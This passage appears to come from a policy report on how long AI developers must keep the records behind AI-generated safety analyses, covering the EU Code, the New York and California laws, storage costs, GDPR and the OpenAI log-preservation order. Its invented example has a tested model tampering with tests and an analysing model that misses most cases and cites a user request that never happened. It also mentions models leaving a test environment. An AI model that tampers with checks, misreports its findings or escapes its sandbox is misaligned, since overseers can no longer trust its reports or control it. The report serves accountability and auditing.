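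Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that opinions differ on how the AI Office can use its powers before a developer releases a model. Soares also writes that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required about an incident in May, when its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a library of software packages. If a report was due, the Act already applies to at least some events during testing.

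Even on the Commission's view, an analysing model that misreads transcripts without anyone noticing falls far short of a loss of control that affects the internal market. The AI Office would probably get access to the analysing model's records only through the model whose release the analysis supported.

### The four kinds of record

The table compares the four kinds of record an auditor needs with the closest provisions of the Code, using the invented example as the test.

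| Kind of record | Closest provisions | Stated period | What the developer might not have kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the analysing model | Measure 7.3(1)(e), how the evaluations were scored; Measure 7.1(2), in the analysing model's own report; Appendix 3.1, reproducibility | Ten years for a description of the evaluation (Measure 10.1); none for the weights | The exact version, if the report mentions only "an internal AI model", and the weights |
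| Configuration | Appendix 3.1, same code, techniques and conditions; Measure 10.1, evaluation strategies | Ten years for a description; none for the settings themselves | The system prompt that defined "minor", the seeds and the scaffold code. Measure 7.1(4) requires a system prompt, but only that of the model the report is about |
| Inputs | Measure 7.3(1)(f), five random samples per evaluation, any informative trajectories and more on request | None | The other 9,983 transcripts, if the report contains the 12 flagged ones and five random ones, and the engineer's remark about relaxed checks |
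| Intermediate outputs | Measure 7.3(1)(e), all relevant results; Measure 10.1, key decisions; Measure 9.4, after a serious incident | None for routine evaluations; five years after a serious incident | The notes on the 20 wrongly cleared transcripts, the draft that rated the risk "low to moderate" and the abandoned runs |

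## What US state laws require developers to keep

As enacted in December 2025, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have required developers to keep, for a fixed period, records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat a safety test. The Code of Practice has no such requirement. New York repealed the rule three months later, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with a much smaller duty to keep records.

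### The replication clause

The first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which state senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in March 2025, required large developers to record information on the tests and test results behind any assessment of a frontier model, in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". Developers had to keep this information for as long as the model was in use plus five years. They also had to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor unredacted material and keep the audit report for the same period. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to keep audit reports for as long as a model was available plus five years, according to the California Legislature's summary.

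New York's legislature narrowed the RAISE Act before passing it in June 2025 as Senate bill 6953-B. That version has no audit requirement. Its replication clause covers only assessments that the Act or the developer's own safety protocol requires, and only "as and when reasonably possible". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

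Developers had to write records that third parties could use, but without the audit, no third party had a right to see them. The attorney general could demand the safety protocol, and could presumably have obtained the test records in a lawsuit. A breach of the clause carried a penalty of up to $10 million, or up to $30 million for a repeat breach.

### Is the analysing model part of the test?

The clause would have covered the 10,000 programming tasks in the invented example if the developer's safety protocol called for them. The protocol probably would have, because the Act required it to describe how the developer tests whether a model could evade its developer's or user's control in a way that makes mass casualties or billion-dollar damage more likely.

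It is less clear whether the clause covered the analysing model, because the Act defined neither "test" nor "testing procedure". On a narrow reading, the test is the 10,000 tasks, and reading the transcripts is part of the assessment that follows. The clause's reference to tests "used in" an assessment supports this distinction. On a broad reading, the test includes the scoring, because the clause covers test results and the result "12 cases of tampering" did not exist until the analysing model had read the transcripts. The Act's description of the protocol also refers to a "testing procedure to evaluate" whether a model poses an unreasonable risk, so the procedure seems to include at least the scoring. The broad reading seems better for the count of 12 and the label "minor", but it is more doubtful whether it also covers the rating of "low".

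The clause covered the records of this analysis because it attached to the model under test, which the developer did deploy. A model that only graded transcripts would not have triggered any duties of its own, because the Act's duties began before a developer "deployed" a model, and its definition of deployment excluded using a model to evaluate other frontier models.

### What replication would have needed

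A third party replicating a testing procedure starts earlier than in any of the three ways of rechecking an analysis, because it collects new transcripts by having the model under test carry out the 10,000 tasks again. For this it needs the tasks, the scaffold, that model's settings and the definition of tampering. On the broad reading, it also needs the analysing model's exact version, system prompt and other settings.

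Following the procedure again doesn't require the old transcripts or the analysing model's notes on them. The developer would still have had to keep information on the test results, but that could mean a verdict on every transcript or only the total. It might also have been able to leave out abandoned runs. If it ran the analysis ten times and kept one run with a "low" result, it could argue that it had "used" only that run in its assessment. "Information on the specific tests" probably doesn't include a model's weights, so once the developer had deleted the weights of either the analysing model or the tested model, a third party could have followed the procedure only with a substitute.

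A replication might also have confirmed the mistake. In the example, the analysing model flagged 12 of the 41 known cases of tampering. If tampering is equally common in the new transcripts and the model misses the same share, the third party would expect 12 flags again, with a standard error of about 3.5. Any count between 5 and 19 would look like a successful replication.

A third party that used a better model to read the new transcripts would expect about 41 flags and would see that something was wrong. Under the broad reading, using that model would depart from the developer's procedure, which includes the grader. Under the narrow reading, the third party would have to supply its own grader anyway. Developers would therefore keep fewer records under the narrow reading, but the check would be more useful, though nobody could find out how the developer had arrived at 12.

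### What New York requires now

Hochul had negotiated changes with lawmakers, and the legislature passed them as a separate bill in March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that they replaced much of the text with California's similar law. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that contains no version of the replication clause.

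The Act was originally due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March, so on a strict count the clause may have been in force for eight days. This probably has no practical importance, since the amendment moved the start to 1 January 2027.

The new text contains one record-keeping duty, which covers redacted information. A developer may redact the documents it publishes under the Act, for instance to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The Act doesn't specify when the five years begin.

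The relevant documents are the developer's frontier AI framework, which describes how it manages catastrophic risks, and the transparency report for each new or substantially modified model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results in that report.

Suppose the report in the example contains this sentence: "An internal AI model read 10,000 transcripts and found 12 minor cases of tampering." If the developer blacks out the two numbers, it has to keep them for five years. The duty doesn't cover the transcripts, the notes or the system prompt, because they were never in the document. If the developer publishes a vaguer sentence that needs no redaction, the duty doesn't require it to keep anything.

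The penalties are weaker too. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only against large developers and only for listed failures. The list includes breaking one's own framework but not destroying redacted information. A large developer that promised in its framework to keep its analysing model's records for ten years would therefore risk a fine for deleting them sooner, although the Act itself doesn't require it to keep them.

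The Act also gives developers an indirect reason to keep more records. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. If the attorney general challenges the rating of "low" eighteen months after release, the developer will want to show what it knew at the time. The analysing model's notes may be its best evidence, though they may also be the best evidence against it, because the notes on 14 transcripts rely on requests that no user made. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to preserve their evaluations, approvals and support for public statements, which is sensible but goes well beyond the statute's wording.

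The state will hold some records itself. Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, by default every three months. Their frameworks must cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight, which arguably includes the risk that a model used for analysis judges related models too leniently. The state could therefore receive a dated summary of the developer's assessment of that risk, but not the full assessment.

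The office may adopt rules to implement the Act and may consider further reporting or publication requirements, though the Act doesn't mention record-keeping among them. Hochul is exploring ways to build on the Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

### California and Illinois

New York copied California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two laws' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The retention duty is also effectively the same, and requires developers to keep redacted material for five years. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers who report serious risks, which the final RAISE Act does not. This could matter for records because an employee may be the only person who can tell an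 auditor that the developer ran an analysis ten times and filed one result.

California's AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, puts the record-keeping duty on auditors. Registered auditors must keep all audit reports and supporting documentation for at least ten years, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. That is three years longer than US financial auditors must keep their files. Each report must cover the audit's scope, results, supporting documentation and limitations, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. From 2029, only registered auditors may conduct covered audits in California. An executive order moved the registry's opening up to 2027, but Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline.

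AB 1405 could help an auditor in the example only if the developer had chosen to commission an audit, which the law doesn't require. The auditor would then keep what it had collected, which might be the system prompt, the developer's criteria and a sample of 50 transcripts. A random sample of 50 has only about a 14% chance of including any of the 29 cases of tampering that the analysing model missed. The developer could delete the other 9,950 transcripts without breaching AB 1405.

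The law also covers only audits of controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood investigated what a group of agents had done and why, so their inquiry would probably fall outside the definition. In that case, the ten-year rule would not have required them to keep the searches they could no longer recall.

A companion law, SB 813, gives developers a reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that the developer had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, as quoted by Mondaq. The auditor's file could then become important evidence, held by someone other than the defendant.

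The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, as similar to California's SB 53 but with required independent safety compliance audits. Its summary of the law gives no retention period for either the developer or the auditor. If the statute leaves the auditor's file to the contract between the two, that contract should specify who keeps the file and for how long, as contracts with outside evaluators should.

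| Law | Who keeps the record | What they keep | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act as signed in December 2025, since repealed | The developer | Test information detailed enough for replication, and the full safety protocol with its revisions | While the model is in use, plus five years |
| RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | The developer | Information it redacted from published documents | Five years |
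| California SB 53 | The developer | Information it redacted from published documents | Five years |
| California AB 1405 | The registered auditor | Audit reports and supporting documentation | At least ten years |
| Illinois SB 315 | Unclear | Unclear, though the law requires independent audits | The Paypers gives no period |

### The case for a replication standard and the case against

Legislators, companies and advocates publicly debated who should check AI developers and which government should write the rules. Both questions are relevant to replication, though less directly than a debate about the clause itself would be.

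Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assembly member who wrote AB 1405, defended it by saying that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). The philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network (2026) supported AB 1405 and SB 813 in similar terms, as complementary measures for safety and accountability. This argument seems to apply more strongly to replication than to audits. An auditor who can't repeat a test has to rely largely on the developer's account of it, and if an AI did the grading, the developer may not know the details.

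The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California laws, objecting that they would create a California-specific regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The same objection could be raised against a replication clause. New York's clause left "sufficient detail" undefined, and no agreed standard specifies which of an AI grader's settings a third party needs. A court might have required less detail than the server's batch sizes, or more than any developer had stored.

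Differences between state laws are a weaker objection to record-keeping requirements than to most other duties, because a developer can comply with two states' requirements by keeping whatever the stricter one demands. Rules on who may act as an auditor, by contrast, can conflict. State laws already differ on other duties. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. A better objection is that detailed records of a test for biological weapons or hacking could be dangerous if they leaked, although New York's clause required developers only to store them.

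OpenAI took a position between the two camps. It supported both California laws and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. A national rule could include a replication standard, but it could also override one set by a state.

In the findings that open the amended Act, New York's legislators call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" because not all developers that voluntarily publish safety frameworks provide consistent and sufficient information. Standard disclosures make developers easier to compare, but they don't help anyone recheck a particular conclusion, because two reports in the same format can rest on analyses of very different quality.

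A post on the forum LessWrong, *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, criticises the amended Act for leaving outside assessment almost entirely to the developer's discretion, and argues that the department in charge lacks the expertise to fill the gap. Gounardes has since introduced another bill, which was still in committee in July 2026. Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits* tracks it.

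The criticism about expertise may now be somewhat weaker. The Paypers reports that New York has launched a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help the state review developers' frameworks. Its staff would be an obvious third party to replicate a developer's tests. However, the amended Act doesn't require developers to keep the records those researchers would need.

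## What keeping the records costs, and how much to keep

A developer that isn't legally required to keep the records of an AI-generated analysis has to decide whether keeping them is worth the cost. We can estimate much of that cost for the invented example, in which an analysing model read 10,000 transcripts of 200,000 tokens each.

### Storage

The estimate rests on these assumptions:

- A token takes about four bytes as text.
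- The analysing model wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning and notes on each transcript.
- It has a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each.
- Its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, come to 10,000 per token in each of 100 layers, also at two bytes each.
- The developer keeps one copy for ten years in the cheapest kind of archive storage, and the price stays the same.

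*AWS S3 Glacier Pricing in 2026* (Kanani, 2026) gives that price as $0.00099 per gigabyte per month on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, or about $119 per terabyte over ten years. AWS lists ¥11 per terabyte per month for its Chinese regions, which is roughly 50% more.

| Record | Size | Ten years of storage |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 8 GB | $0.95 |
| The analysing model's reasoning and notes | 0.2 GB | $0.02 |
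| Fingerprints of the model's internal state | 1 to 60 GB | $0.12 to $7 |
| Weights | 2 TB | $238 |
| Activations, one layer | 40 TB | $4,752 |
| Activations, all 100 layers | 4,000 TB | $475,200 |

The transcripts, which would take a person fifty working years to read, cost less than a dollar to keep for ten years. Extra runs add little data because they share the same inputs. If the developer ran the analysis ten times, the other nine runs would add 1.8 GB of output. The price of storage is therefore no reason to delete abandoned runs.

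Text is cheap to store even at a much larger scale. Anthropic gathered 481 million transcripts for its search. If they were all as long as the ones in the example, which they almost certainly are not, they would take up 385 TB and cost about $46,000 to store for ten years.

Kanani warns that the hidden cost of archive storage is retrieving the data. Restoring 10 TB costs $200 and takes 12 hours. At that rate, the weights would cost $40 to restore and the transcripts 16 cents.

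Activations are the only item that is expensive to store, and a developer that keeps the weights and the text can recompute them when needed. There seems to be little reason to delete the weights and save activations instead. Even activations for just the last 100 tokens the model wrote about each transcript would take 2 TB, as much as the weights, and they couldn't be used to re-run the analysis or check the text.

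### One re-run

Model prices vary widely and change often, so this estimate uses prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million tokens written. Reading one transcript costs $1.00 and writing the notes costs 12.5 cents. Re-running the analysis on all 10,000 transcripts costs $11,250. A developer using its own model probably pays less, because it pays for computing rather than list prices.

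The auditor's ten re-runs on the 20 wrongly cleared transcripts would cost $225. Measuring run-to-run variation on about 1,000 transcripts would cost about as much as the analysis itself. An open-ended investigation costs far more than a single reading. The inquiry at OpenAI took about $400,000 worth of model use.

Human review is much more expensive. If a qualified reader costs $100 an hour and takes ten hours per transcript, each transcript costs $1,000 to read. Reading the 20 wrongly cleared transcripts would cost up to $20,000, more than re-running the whole analysis. An auditor would have to read 1,400 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 20, which would cost $1.4 million. Good notes from the analysing model can reduce these costs, because a reader can go straight to the passages that the notes cite.

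### Keeping the old model usable

A re-run at list price is possible only while someone still serves the model. After that, the developer has to load the old weights and run the model itself. If each chip has 100 GB of memory, the weights fill 20 chips. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, a three-day re-run would cost about $4,300, but keeping the 20 chips reserved for ten years would cost about $5.3 million. That is too much to spend on a possible audit, so the developer has to keep the software and rent hardware when needed.

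The saved software may stop working with available hardware. A container image preserves the serving program and its libraries at almost no cost, but it still needs a compatible driver and chip. If newer chips can't run the old program, the developer has to move the weights to newer software, and an auditor then has to allow for larger numerical differences. Cankaya's program that imitates the rounding of older GPUs could help with checks of the text, though not yet for most of the largest models.

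A developer can find such problems early by rebuilding the old set-up once a year, sending it a hundred stored requests and comparing the answers. If the test takes one engineer a week each year, it costs about $4,000 a year, or $40,000 over ten years. That is about 170 times the price of storing the weights, although one yearly test covers every analysis the model did. Nobody will fix security holes in the old program, so the developer should run it on machines with no outside connection.

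### Guarding and redacting

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters. The Code of Practice requires a developer that keeps an unreleased grading model for ten years to guard it for that whole time. This may add little work if the old weights have the same protections as the current ones, but every further copy gives thieves another target. The case for placing copies outside the company is therefore much stronger for transcripts and notes than for weights.

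Some transcripts are also dangerous. The programming tasks in the example are harmless, but the transcript of a successful run in a test of hacking skill contains working instructions for an attack. A developer can store such transcripts in a separate archive that only a few people can open, and keep the verdicts and scores in the ordinary one. An auditor then needs special permission to read those transcripts, but can still see how many there are and what the analysing model concluded from them.

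Redaction is slow because someone has to read the text first. At the rates above, redacting all 10,000 transcripts by hand would cost $10 million, so it makes sense for a developer to redact only what an outsider asks for. A model could do the work for about the price of a re-run, but it might leave in a secret or remove the sentence that explains a verdict. Either way, the developer would have to keep the original text and a list of the cuts.

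### Personal data

Privacy law may stop a developer from keeping records that it can afford to store. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5, an organisation may keep personal data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require. It may keep the data longer for archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, with safeguards. The article sets no number of years, so the developer has to name a purpose and justify how long it lasts. "Rechecking this release decision while the model is in use" is a purpose with an end, but "somebody may want to check one day" has no end and would justify keeping anything.

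A legal duty to keep records gives an organisation a purpose for keeping the personal data in them. Article 6 of the GDPR allows organisations to process personal data where this is necessary to comply with a legal obligation. Under Article 17, a person can't insist on the erasure of data that the organisation needs to comply with such an obligation, or to bring or defend a legal claim.

But the duty justifies keeping only what it requires. On its narrow reading, the ten-year rule in the Code of Practice covers a description of the evaluations, which a developer can write without naming anyone. The Code is also voluntary, so it is doubtful that it creates a legal obligation in the GDPR's sense. A developer that wants to keep raw transcripts with personal data for ten years would probably have to rely on its "legitimate interests", another ground in Article 6, and weigh them against the interests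 of the people concerned. Only EU law or the law of a member state counts as a legal obligation under Article 6, so a duty under New York or California law isn't enough by itself.

The 10,000 transcripts contain almost no personal data, because the developer wrote the tasks itself. The main exceptions are staff names, such as that of the engineer who remarked that users often relax the checks. The developer can replace each name with a code and store the key separately. Other safety analyses raise harder privacy questions. The contractors' chats that Claude Sonnet 5 read for Anthropic, and the records of Claude's activity inside the company, contain whatever the people involved chose to write.

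Erasing one person's data can also conflict with a hash chain, since removing an entry breaks every later hash. The developer can avoid this by adding a long random string to each record, hashing the result, and chaining those hashes instead of the records themselves. If it later has to erase a record, it deletes the text and the random string but keeps the hash, which nobody can then trace back to the person. An auditor can still verify the chain and see where a record was removed.

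### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

The best-documented dispute over keeping AI records concerns ChatGPT users' conversations. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles, and other publishers joined. They wanted ChatGPT's logs because these might show the system reproducing their work. OpenAI kept tens of billions of conversations, but it removed chats within 30 days of users deleting them and removed most business customers' data after 30 days.

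In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep everything. The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused, but she asked whether OpenAI could set apart or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted, and for the legal reason "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". By May OpenAI had not given her an answer that satisfied her. Her order of 13 May, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025), directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

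According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and the interface through which businesses use its models. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, or business customers whose contracts bar OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI put the data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open, and only to meet legal obligations. The same arrangement would suit a developer's most sensitive safety records.

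OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that the conversations it already kept were more than enough for a representative sample. In her reply of 16 May, Wang questioned whether the deleted chats resembled the kept ones, as that argument assumed. She imagined a user who had found a way around the newspaper's paywall, heard about the lawsuit and asked OpenAI to delete everything. If many users did that, the remaining chats would understate how often people got around the paywall, however many chats there were.

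OpenAI (2025) then took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein. In its brief of 3 June, it called the worry speculation and pointed out that the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data would have nothing to do with their claims. It said the burden included months of engineering time and harm to users' trust. The public version blacks out the exact time and the sums of money, so outsiders can't learn what compliance would have cost. Storage was probably a small part of the cost. If 50 billion conversations averaged 1,000 tokens each, their text would take 200 TB and cost about $200 a month to archive. Much of the expense seems to have come from changing systems that OpenAI had built to delete data.

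Stein rejected the objection on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright.

In October, the two sides agreed to end OpenAI's duty to keep new data as of 26 September, after about four and a half months (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, 2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests that came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to several dozen listed web domains.

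Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025), in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, attribute the European exception to privacy compliance. In the months in between, OpenAI had to obey a US court that had expressly set privacy laws aside. In its statement, OpenAI said only that it was complying "because we must follow the law", and did not claim that the order satisfied the GDPR.

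Maatman and colleagues, who are lawyers advising companies, recommend building systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product, and tracking the volume, cost and privacy burden of what a company preserves. Both suit safety records. A developer that already has a way to pause deletion can respond to an incident the same day, while one that has to build it first may lose a month of transcripts.

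### Whether candid records lose lawsuits

The copyright case also supports the argument that a developer should keep less because lawyers will use its records against it, staff who know this will write less candidly, and the safety analysis will get worse.

In the United States, records that AI companies keep can be used against them in court. In March 2026 Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal and 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). A filing by the publishers suing OpenAI, made public in September, quotes the head of ChatGPT as calling the company's products "largely substitutive" for publishers, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Microsoft executives' quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense*. This undercuts OpenAI's claim that it doesn't compete with them. Claimants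 in the EU may find such records harder to get. The EU has dropped a proposed directive that would have given them access to documentation on high-risk systems, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025). However, its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 2026, lets courts order disclosure.

However, deleting records is also risky. *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the publishers asked the judge to punish OpenAI, accusing it of hiding and destroying evidence. OpenAI called the allegations blatantly false. One possible sanction would bar it from relying on a sample of 20 million chats (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026), so a company accused of deleting some of its records may be unable to use the rest in its own defence. Under the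 US federal rules, a party to a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant data. If it destroyed data to deprive the other side of them, the court may tell the jury to assume the data were unfavourable to that party. The duty starts when a company should expect a lawsuit. Routine deletion before then is usually lawful, so the incentive to delete is strongest early, when nobody yet knows which records will matter.

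Candid remarks look worse in court than they did when someone wrote them. Press reports of the September filing give an example from Microsoft's director of applied science. According to CNA, he said that "millions of people" would regard the AI companies' use of their work as an astonishing theft. According to The Standard's *NYT alleges Microsoft, OpenAI knew using news content was theft* (2026), he called it an astonishing theft himself. Microsoft says that his comments reflect one employee's perspective. In the invented example, the notes include the phrase "possibly deliberate" and a first draft that rated the risk "low to moderate". A claimant's lawyer would show both to a jury.

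A fuller record gives the developer some protection against this, but only if it had a good reason for changing the rating. Its lawyer can then show the jury the reasoning that led from "low to moderate" to "low", so the jury doesn't have to guess from the two ratings alone.

The case documents don't settle whether people then write less candidly. It seems plausible that engineers who have read their colleagues' messages in the newspaper will phone each other instead of writing. There is less reason to expect this of an analysing model, which has no career to protect and whose notes are the main record at issue here. But the developer decides what the model writes, and could tell it to leave out doubts or to produce no notes. The wording of the request may also matter. When Anthropic described a question to Mythos 5 as a private note that the operators would not read, the model acknowledged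 possible harm about twice as often. A system prompt that mentions lawyers or regulators might make a model less candid, though nobody seems to have tested that on an analysing model.

Even if all these steps hold, developers need not delete records, because they could keep them and limit who can use them. Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbours, rules that shield good-faith safety research and auditing from liability as long as the auditors follow good practice. They intend their proposal to avoid leaving harm without a remedy. It would have to go further to cover a developer's own internal analysis, and legislators might well hesitate to shield the company whose model caused the harm.

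*Catastrophic Liability* argues the opposite, that thorough documentation lowers a developer's liability. American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, not merely by what was usual in the trade. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat owner at fault for having no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. Kierans and colleagues infer that courts may treat voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, as evidence of what is reasonable. A developer that followed such a standard and recorded its decisions can then prove that it took care. They cite research on the nuclear industry in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that comprehensive governance documentation can significantly reduce liability.

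The evidence comes from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity. Kierans and colleagues cite no AI developer that won a case, or paid less, because of its records. The nuclear comparison is imperfect because a 1957 US law caps what the industry pays after an accident, and AI developers have no such cap. Kierans and colleagues argue that transparency benefits everyone in the long run, but they claim lower liability only for responsible developers, which leaves careless ones with a reason to delete their records.

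A developer that doesn't know whether its records would help or hurt it in a lawsuit can weigh the two outcomes. Suppose good records would cut the expected payout by $20 million and damaging ones would raise it by $30 million. Keeping the records then saves money on average if the chance that they are good exceeds 30/(20 + 30), or 60%. A developer that wouldn't keep them on those terms probably doubts its own safety analysis. In the invented example, the records would have hurt the developer in part, because 14 notes contain the false request. But the same notes would show that the analysing model made the mistake and that nobody on the staff knew, which could help the developer defend its good faith.

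The reasoning in the tugboat case could also apply to the records. A court might ask why a company didn't keep its evidence when doing so would have cost 95 cents. The analogy is loose, since a missing radio contributed to the loss of the cargo, while a missing transcript only makes a loss harder to explain.

### Four policies for the same transcripts

Suppose the developer in the example had to choose one of four policies on the day of the release:

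1. It keeps everything except the activations for ten years.
2. It keeps the configuration, the weights, the 12 flagged transcripts and a random 1,000 of the others, each with the model's notes.
3. It keeps only the written conclusion and hashes of all the other records.
4. It keeps everything for twelve months, and longer if an incident occurs in that time.

The table gives the position eighteen months later, when users catch the model tampering with tests.

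| Policy | Storage | Re-reading | Re-running | Fresh analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | $239 over ten years | Possible for every transcript | Possible while the old model can still run | Possible |
| Random sample | $238 over ten years | Possible for the 12 flagged transcripts and probably about two of the 20 wrongly cleared ones | Possible, but only on the kept transcripts | Possible, but gives only an estimate of the total |
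| Hashes and conclusion | Less than a cent | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible from the original evidence |
| Twelve months | $24 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible from the original evidence |

The random sample saves less than a dollar compared with keeping everything. The analysing model missed 29 cases of tampering, and a random 1,000 of the cleared transcripts would have a 95% chance of including at least one. A newer model that read the sample would find about three and could estimate the number of missed cases at about 29, give or take 16. An auditor could tell that the original count of 12 was too low, but could not identify most of the missed cases. If a customer complained about behaviour in one particular cleared transcript, there would be only a one in ten chance that the developer still had it.

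A sample works much better when the full set is enormous. OpenAI's figure implies that at most six in every 100,000 ChatGPT conversations were relevant to the publishers' claims. At that rate, a sample of 20 million would contain about 1,200 relevant conversations. Sampling therefore makes sense for very large collections of users' conversations, where every extra record adds to the privacy burden. Wang's worry applies here too, because an auditor can't assume that the deleted transcripts resembled the kept ones if the developer picked its sample after seeing the results. The developer can address this by choosing the random sample before the analysis starts and sending a hash of the list to an outsider.

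The third policy saves the most space but leaves little to check. The hashes would help only if a transcript turned up somewhere else, for instance with an outside evaluator. An auditor could rerun the 10,000 tasks on the released model, but that would test the model today and would not explain how the developer arrived at "low". Hashes are worth keeping alongside the full records but are a poor replacement for them.

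How well the fourth policy works depends on how long doubts take to appear. If users had caught the tampering after ten months, the developer would still have had everything, but the period ended six months before they caught it. Suppose doubts arise eighteen months after release on average, and are equally likely to arise in any month if they haven't yet. The records would still exist when doubts arose in 49% of cases with a twelve-month period, 86% with a three-year period and 96% with a five-year period. Going from one year to five raises the storage bill in the example from $24 to $119.

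The definition of an incident matters just as much. Anthropic found its January break-in only in August. A rule that extended the retention period only after the developer's own incidents would have taken effect seven months after the break-in, when any records with a shorter period had already been deleted. A better rule would also count serious incidents at other developers, complaints from customers, and a discovery that the analysing model was biased. Staff would need to be able to stop deletion on the day they learned of any of these.

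For the transcripts in the example, the first policy is the best of the four, because the evidence is cheap to store, mostly free of personal data and not dangerous. The fourth policy is better for analyses of real users' conversations, because it sets the end date that the GDPR's storage limitation calls for. A developer can still keep the analysing model's verdicts and scores for longer if it removes anything that identifies the users.
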